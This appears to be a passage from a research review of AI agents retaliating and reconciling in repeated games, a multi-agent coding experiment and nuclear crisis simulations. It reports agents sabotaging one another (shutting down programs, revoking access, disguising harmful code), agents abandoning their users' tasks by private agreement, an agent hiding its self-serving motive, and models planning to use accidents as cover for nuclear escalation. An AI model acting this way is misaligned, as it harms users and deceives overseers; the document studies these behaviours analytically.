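Tennant and colleagues rewarded one model for the collective payoff and trained another on a moral rule, which penalized it for defecting against a partner that had just cooperated. The first learned to cooperate almost unconditionally, and the second learned a reciprocal policy. The penalty discourages unprovoked defection but doesn't distinguish between punishing a defection and forgiving it. It therefore gives the model no reason to end an echo, in which every retaliation answers a real defection.

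If misreadings were injected during training, the training program would penalise retaliation against a misread cooperator only if it based the penalty on the partner's actual move rather than on what the agent saw. With that penalty, the agent still could not recognise individual mistakes, but it would learn to be more cautious about retaliating in situations where apparent defections were often false.

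It is uncertain whether habits learned in such games carry over to work involving messages and files. Tennant and colleagues found that some moral strategies transferred to other simple games, but *MoralReason* (2025) argues that those games are too similar to the training game to show that the model had learned a general principle. *Pedagogical Games* reports that training with moral rewards on purely numerical games reduced harmful actions by up to 35% in unrelated interactive environments. This happened only when the model trained on repeated public goods games, in which players decide how much to contribute to a shared pool, and not when it trained on two-player reciprocity games. An agent that learns to forgive in the prisoner's dilemma may therefore be no more forgiving of another agent's ambiguous message.

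### Training on examples

Developers can also train a model on examples of good responses instead of waiting for a rare situation to occur. In *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (2025), researchers calculated the best choices for a self-interested player and a moral one, then trained GPT-4o on those choices. The same approach could supply thousands of examples in which a reliable partner appears to defect once and the agent asks a question or keeps cooperating. But the examples would also have to show when the agent should stop being patient.

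In *The Memory Curse*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a model on a style of reasoning. They also had seven models play four repeated games for up to 500 rounds and varied how many past rounds the models could see. Seeing more rounds reduced cooperation in 18 of the 28 combinations of model and game. GPT-OSS-20B's cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma fell from 92% with two visible rounds to 21% with 80. Liu and colleagues suggest that an occasional defection leads to retaliation, and the record of both stays in the prompt and encourages more defection. Replacing the record with an invented cooperative one of the same length restored much of the cooperation, so prompt length was not the main cause.

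They then trained Mistral-7B on reasoning from a public goods game about the long-term benefits of cooperation. With 80 rounds visible, cooperation rose by between 15 and 79 percentage points across the four games. The model may simply have learned to cooperate, since 98% of the selected examples ended in cooperation. Games between agents built on the same model can't show whether the trained model would still punish an exploiter.

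Ordinary training for chat and instruction-following may make long histories more harmful to cooperation. In *Coopshift*, Liu, Du and colleagues (2026) compared seven models at different stages of training. When the visible history grew from two rounds to forty, cooperation fell by about 1 percentage point in the original models, 8 points after training on example responses and 11 points after further training on preferences or rewards. The original models are a doubtful baseline, because in a three-player prisoner's dilemma they cooperated in 53% to 54% of moves whatever the payoffs, which is close to what guessing would produce. The later versions cooperated in only 9% to 16% of moves.

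Researchers can also adjust a model's forgiveness without further training. *Persona Vectors in Games* (2026) shifted a model's internal activations in a direction associated with forgiveness, and a GPT model judged the responses more forgiving in every game tested. But shifting the activations the opposite way also raised the ratings in some versions of the prisoner's dilemma, so the method is not yet reliable enough to set a particular forgiveness rate.

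## Conflicts between agents in open-ended simulations

In a prisoner's dilemma, the harshest reply to a suspected betrayal is to defect. An agent that controls a computer, or plays the leader of a nuclear-armed state, has many more options. Simulations with these options can show whether punishments grow more severe and whether agents find their own ways to make peace. The agents in the studies below also had real conflicts of interest, so misreading alone cannot explain why they fought.

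### Three agents rewriting one program

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes an experiment in which three copies of a Claude model worked for four hours on the same backend, the part of an application that runs on a server. Each copy had instructions to migrate it from Python to a different language, one to Rust, another to Go and the third to TypeScript. Each copy worked on its own virtual machine, the backend ran on a fourth, and none of the copies knew about the others at first. Anthropic ran 120 episodes with each model.

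In this situation, an agent that has just installed a Rust version may soon find a Go version in its place. All the models tested quickly assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose and began to sabotage each other. They shut down each other's programs, removed each other's access and disguised harmful code as a rival's work. Some set their attacks to repeat automatically.

The agents were right that others were interfering with their work but wrong about the reason. At the start, each was only following its instructions and did not know that it had rivals. The agents then made their belief in hostility true by acting on it, because once one agent had sabotaged another, the victim was right to see an attack. Similarly, only the first retaliation in the echo responds to an imagined offence.

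Some of the sabotage could also cause further misreadings. Disguised code gives the other agents false evidence about who did what. An automated attack can continue after the agent that wrote it has decided to stop fighting, so the victim still sees that agent as hostile.

Anthropic describes the sabotage as increasingly aggressive, so these conflicts are escalating spirals, unlike the echo, where every retaliation is equally severe. Agents may escalate because an action that could end the conflict looks more attractive the longer the conflict lasts. For example, a Mythos Preview agent considered revoking the others' administrator rights. It noted that this could harm real colleagues, but weighed that against an endless cycle of installations that would leave the backend unusable.

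Agents can also block each other's work without sabotage. In another of Anthropic's experiments, agents shared a system that could process only a limited number of jobs. With no other way to coordinate, they flooded it with automated requests. In one run, the system accepted 117 jobs out of 2.4 million requests. An agent could easily have mistaken the congestion for deliberate obstruction.

### How the conflicts ended

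Anthropic sorted the episodes into four outcomes. A conflict ended by force if one agent locked the others out, and by passivity if all but one stopped taking part. It ended in a truce if all three agreed on a resolution. The remaining episodes were still unsettled after four hours.

Truces ended 98% of the 120 episodes with Mythos 5. Most episodes with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled. Episodes with Opus 4.8, Mythos Preview and Mythos 5 mostly settled within two hours.

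The figure for Mythos 5 is based on final outcomes, so it leaves out any damage done before a truce. In some runs with Mythos Preview and Mythos 5, one agent locked the others out, then reversed the lockout and agreed to a truce. Anthropic counts these runs as truces and writes that Mythos-class models often locked others out before resolving a conflict productively. It concludes that more capable models are not necessarily better coordinated and can take forceful action more quickly.

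According to Anthropic, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 kept escalating because they repeatedly failed to consider the other agents' goals. This is plausible, but newer models differ from older ones in many ways. Researchers could test the explanation by telling the older models about the other agents' instructions and seeing whether they stop fighting.

### What went into a truce

Agents ended the conflict when they recognised that the others had incompatible instructions and were not simply hostile. In many of these episodes, they left apologies in files or in notes attached to code changes. They also removed their harmful code, explained the conflict and asked a human to intervene.

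The explanation corrects the misreading by replacing a hostile motive with an ordinary one. In the apology, an agent accepts responsibility for the sabotage that followed. For instance, an Opus 4.8 agent wrote that its peers had behaved with integrity and that it had behaved badly.

Cleaning up stops any attacks that would otherwise continue automatically. The other agents can also check that it was done, whereas an apology alone could be false. Asking for a human addresses the conflict over which language the backend should use, which somebody still has to decide after the misunderstanding is cleared up.

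Anthropic does not report how often agents apologised in episodes where the conflict did not settle, so it is unclear how much the apologies helped. An agent may have apologised because it had already decided to stop fighting. The controlled apology experiments in an earlier section have the same weakness, because the models chose when to apologise.

In several episodes, Mythos 5 agents settled the matter with a tournament, agreeing to compare the three versions' performance and keep the fastest. In one case, the Rust agent expected to win on the criteria it planned to propose, and it reminded itself in its private reasoning not to appear to have chosen them for that reason. The Go and TypeScript agents accepted defeat and gave up their migrations.

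*The Agents Called a Truce. Why Did the Users Still Lose?* (2026), a commentary on the experiment, points out that two of the three agents had abandoned their users' requests under an agreement made among themselves. For those two users, losing the tournament has the same result as being locked out, because they don't get the migration either way. Counting truces measures how well the agents stopped fighting, but a developer also needs to know whether anyone with the authority to change the instructions had approved the settlement.

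### Why this is not a clean test of misreading

The three agents could not all have succeeded, even if they had understood each other perfectly, because only one version could replace the backend. An agent that forgave all interference and let the others overwrite its work would have failed its task. The experiment therefore can't show how much of the sabotage happened because the agents misjudged each other's motives and how much happened because of their instructions.

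Researchers could distinguish sabotage caused by misreading from sabotage caused by conflicting tasks by varying the tasks and what the agents know about each other. Half of the groups would have compatible tasks. Each agent in these groups would migrate a different part of the backend, so all could succeed, but an installation would occasionally overwrite another agent's files by accident. In half of the compatible groups and half of the conflicting ones, the agents would know from the start who else was working and why. Sabotage between agents with compatible tasks would then be evidence of misreading, especially if it were rarer among agents who knew about each other.

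According to the commentary, the researchers deliberately gave the agents both the contradictory tasks and the administrator rights. The outcome shares therefore don't measure how often such conflicts happen in ordinary use. Anthropic says behaviour in a real deployment inspired the experiment, but gives no details of that case.

All three agents in an episode were also copies of one model, and copies tend to make the same choices. When Anthropic started 30 agents at once on another project, 18 gave their code branches the same name. In Anthropic's iterated prisoner's dilemma with communication, the agents all settled on the same strategy and defected at the same time.

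The calculations in earlier sections assumed that errors were independent, but copies of a model may tend to misread the same situations. If two cooperating tit-for-tat agents both misread the other's move in round 3, both defect in round 4, and each then copies a real defection. They settle into mutual defection instead of the alternating defections that follow a single misreading. A single ambiguous event that both agents misread could therefore do more damage than independent errors of the same frequency.

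### War games with accidents

In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) studied five models from 2023, including GPT-4 and Claude 2. In each simulation, eight agents built on the same model governed fictional nations for 14 simulated days, choosing from 27 actions that ranged from trade agreements to nuclear strikes. Most of the models escalated even when the simulation began without a conflict. The agents tended to enter arms races, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. Some nations had conflicting goals from the start, so an arms race could begin without a misunderstanding.

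*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) adds random accidents to its simulation, which makes it closer to the models of noise. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two rival nuclear powers in 21 games. Each pair of models played six games, and each model also played one game against a copy of itself.

On every turn, each player assessed the situation and predicted the opponent's next action. Each then announced an intended action, which Payne calls a signal, and chose an action that did not have to match it. Both players' actions took effect at the same time. The players had 30 options, from complete surrender to an all-out nuclear attack. They saw a description of each option but not the numerical value Payne used to score it.

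When a player chose a nuclear option, even if it only announced that it was considering nuclear weapons, the program could simulate an accident by replacing the choice with one that was one to three steps harsher, never milder. The probability of an accident was 5%, 10% or 15%, depending on the assessed risk of miscalculation. One step was enough to turn a nuclear threat into a nuclear strike.

At least one accident occurred in 18 of the 21 games (86%), but there were only 46 among about 650 actions (roughly 7%). The side that the scenario designated as the aggressor had 34 of the 46 accidents, which Payne attributes to its more frequent nuclear actions.

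These were implementation errors. The player that had the accident knew it was unintended, while its opponent saw only the harsher action. In theory, contrition can repair such errors.

### What the opponent saw

The models' prompts encouraged them to consider disclosing accidents, and they could have done so in a public statement, but none did. They knew privately when an action was an accident, as contrition requires, but some planned to exploit the confusion instead. Claude reasoned that an accident could provide cover for a deliberate nuclear deployment, and Gemini planned to use the impression that it was more willing to take risks than it really was.

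Disclosure might also have come too late to prevent the first response. According to Payne's description, players saw each other's signals only on the following turn. If A had an accident in turn 7 and explained it in turn 8, B would have chosen its turn 8 action before seeing the explanation.

The opponent's prompt also made accidents look like broken promises. For each of the last five turns, it showed the other player's signal next to the action and marked actions that escalated far beyond the signal. The most serious nuclear cases also went into a record of "significant past deceptions", where each entry lost about 15% of its weight per turn and so kept about a fifth of it after ten turns. A large accident would therefore be recorded as a deception before the opponent had interpreted it.

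Payne reports that models interpreted their opponents' accidents as deliberate aggression. After one of Claude's accidents, for example, GPT-5.2 wrote that Claude was consistently biased towards escalation and that its signals were unreliable. Payne sees this as the fundamental attribution error, the tendency to explain other people's behaviour by their character and overlook their circumstances. His evidence consists of quotations, and he does not report how often opponents retaliated after an accident.

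Gemini had some reason to be suspicious. Claude often went further than it had signaled on purpose, and after another accident Gemini noted that Claude had exceeded its signals in four of the last five turns. Even with a 15% chance of an accident per turn, four accidents in five turns would be extremely unlikely.

By Payne's measure, about 105 actions went well beyond the player's signal. Assuming all 46 accidents went that far, they made up about 44% of such actions if the 105 includes them, or about 30% if it counts only actions the players chose. An opponent that assumed intent would therefore usually have been right, but accidents were common enough that it should have considered them. Payne does not say whether the players knew that their opponents could have accidents.

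Models sometimes made the opposite mistake and read deliberate escalation as a lack of control. In one game, Claude repeatedly went further than it had signaled as a strategy, but GPT-5.2 attributed this to poor self-calibration and lost decisively. Being more willing to suspect an accident would have made this mistake worse.

### How often opponents backed down

Payne gives several figures for how often the opponent de-escalated on the next turn.

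| After the player | Cases | Opponent de-escalated |
|---|---|---|
| chose any nuclear-level action | 268 | 25% |
| used nuclear weapons or went further, according to the main text | not stated | 18% |
| used nuclear weapons or went further, according to the breakdown by model | 28 | 14% |
| made a conditional threat | 285 | 27% |

The first figure includes announcements and threats, while the next two cover only nuclear strikes and the options above them. If the 18% is also based on 28 cases, it differs from the 14% by one case. None of the figures separates accidents from deliberate actions, so they cannot show how opponents respond to an error.

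De-escalation here means a less aggressive action. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even a symbolic one. The mildest option they chose, returning all forces to their pre-crisis positions, made up 6.9% of actions.

The rules gave the players little reason to make concessions. The player that took the harsher action generally gained territory from the other, and a large enough lead won the game, although fighting weakened both sides' forces. A player that ignored an accidental strike could therefore fall behind if the opponent continued to escalate, and the game offered no shared reward for returning to cooperation.

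### What made the crises more severe

The same scenario escalated to very different levels depending on the players. The table covers three games in which each leader risked losing allies by appearing weak.

| Players | Harshest action in the game | Turns |
|---|---|---|
| Claude and Gemini | threat to destroy major cities | 16 |
| GPT-5.2 and Claude | nuclear attack on a military base in the opponent's homeland | 19 |
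| Two copies of GPT-5.2 | announcement that nuclear weapons were under consideration | 40 |

Each pair played only one game, so the differences could partly reflect chance. But the game between two copies of GPT-5.2 shows that a long record of tension doesn't always lead to harsher actions.

Deadlines seemed to matter even more for GPT-5.2. In games without a deadline, the median of its harshest actions was the forward deployment of nuclear weapons, but in games with one, it lay between a threat to destroy cities and a final nuclear warning. Payne acknowledges that the games with deadlines also used different scenarios, so he cannot fully isolate the effect of time pressure.

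GPT-5.2 reached all-out nuclear war twice, both times because of an accident. It had chosen several limited nuclear strikes in one game and a final warning in the other. Both games ended on the turn when the accident happened, so they provide no evidence of how an opponent would have retaliated.

One scenario comes closer to a misreading than the accidents do. Both players read in the same briefing that their opponent was preparing a massive nuclear strike and that whoever struck first would probably survive. In one game, Gemini launched an all-out nuclear attack by turn 4, partly because it interpreted its opponent's warnings as a cover for final preparations.

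Claude was more sceptical in a game with the same briefing. It noted that the intelligence had significant gaps and that acting on it could cause the war it was trying to avoid, so it opened by returning its forces to their original positions. By turn 4, it was considering that both sides might be mistaking each other's defensive preparations for an attack. Gemini responded to this patience by de-escalating. Claude then gradually escalated and won, so its doubts about the warning prevented an early war but did not lead to lasting cooperation.

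### Measuring the effect of an accident

Payne's simulation gives agents long histories and lets punishments grow, neither of which is possible in a short game with two moves. But all the games used the accident system. Three happened to have no accidents, but these may have been games with fewer nuclear actions. Payne also acknowledges that 21 games are too few for robust statistical confidence in all the findings. The accidents are not fully independent either, because several could occur in the same game.

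Chance decided which nuclear actions became harsher than intended, so researchers could use the data to estimate how much further escalation an accident caused. They could take all turns on which players chose a nuclear threat at the same assessed risk, then compare the opponents' next actions after threats that went through as intended with those after threats that became strikes. Payne has published the code and results, but the estimate would be imprecise because the 46 accidents are spread across many options and scenarios.

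That comparison would still not show whether opponents misjudged intent, because accidental and deliberate strikes look the same to them. Researchers would also need games in which some players could see what their opponent intended, as in the experiments with people. If those players retaliated less after accidents than the others did, the difference would measure how much retaliation came from not knowing the opponent's intent.
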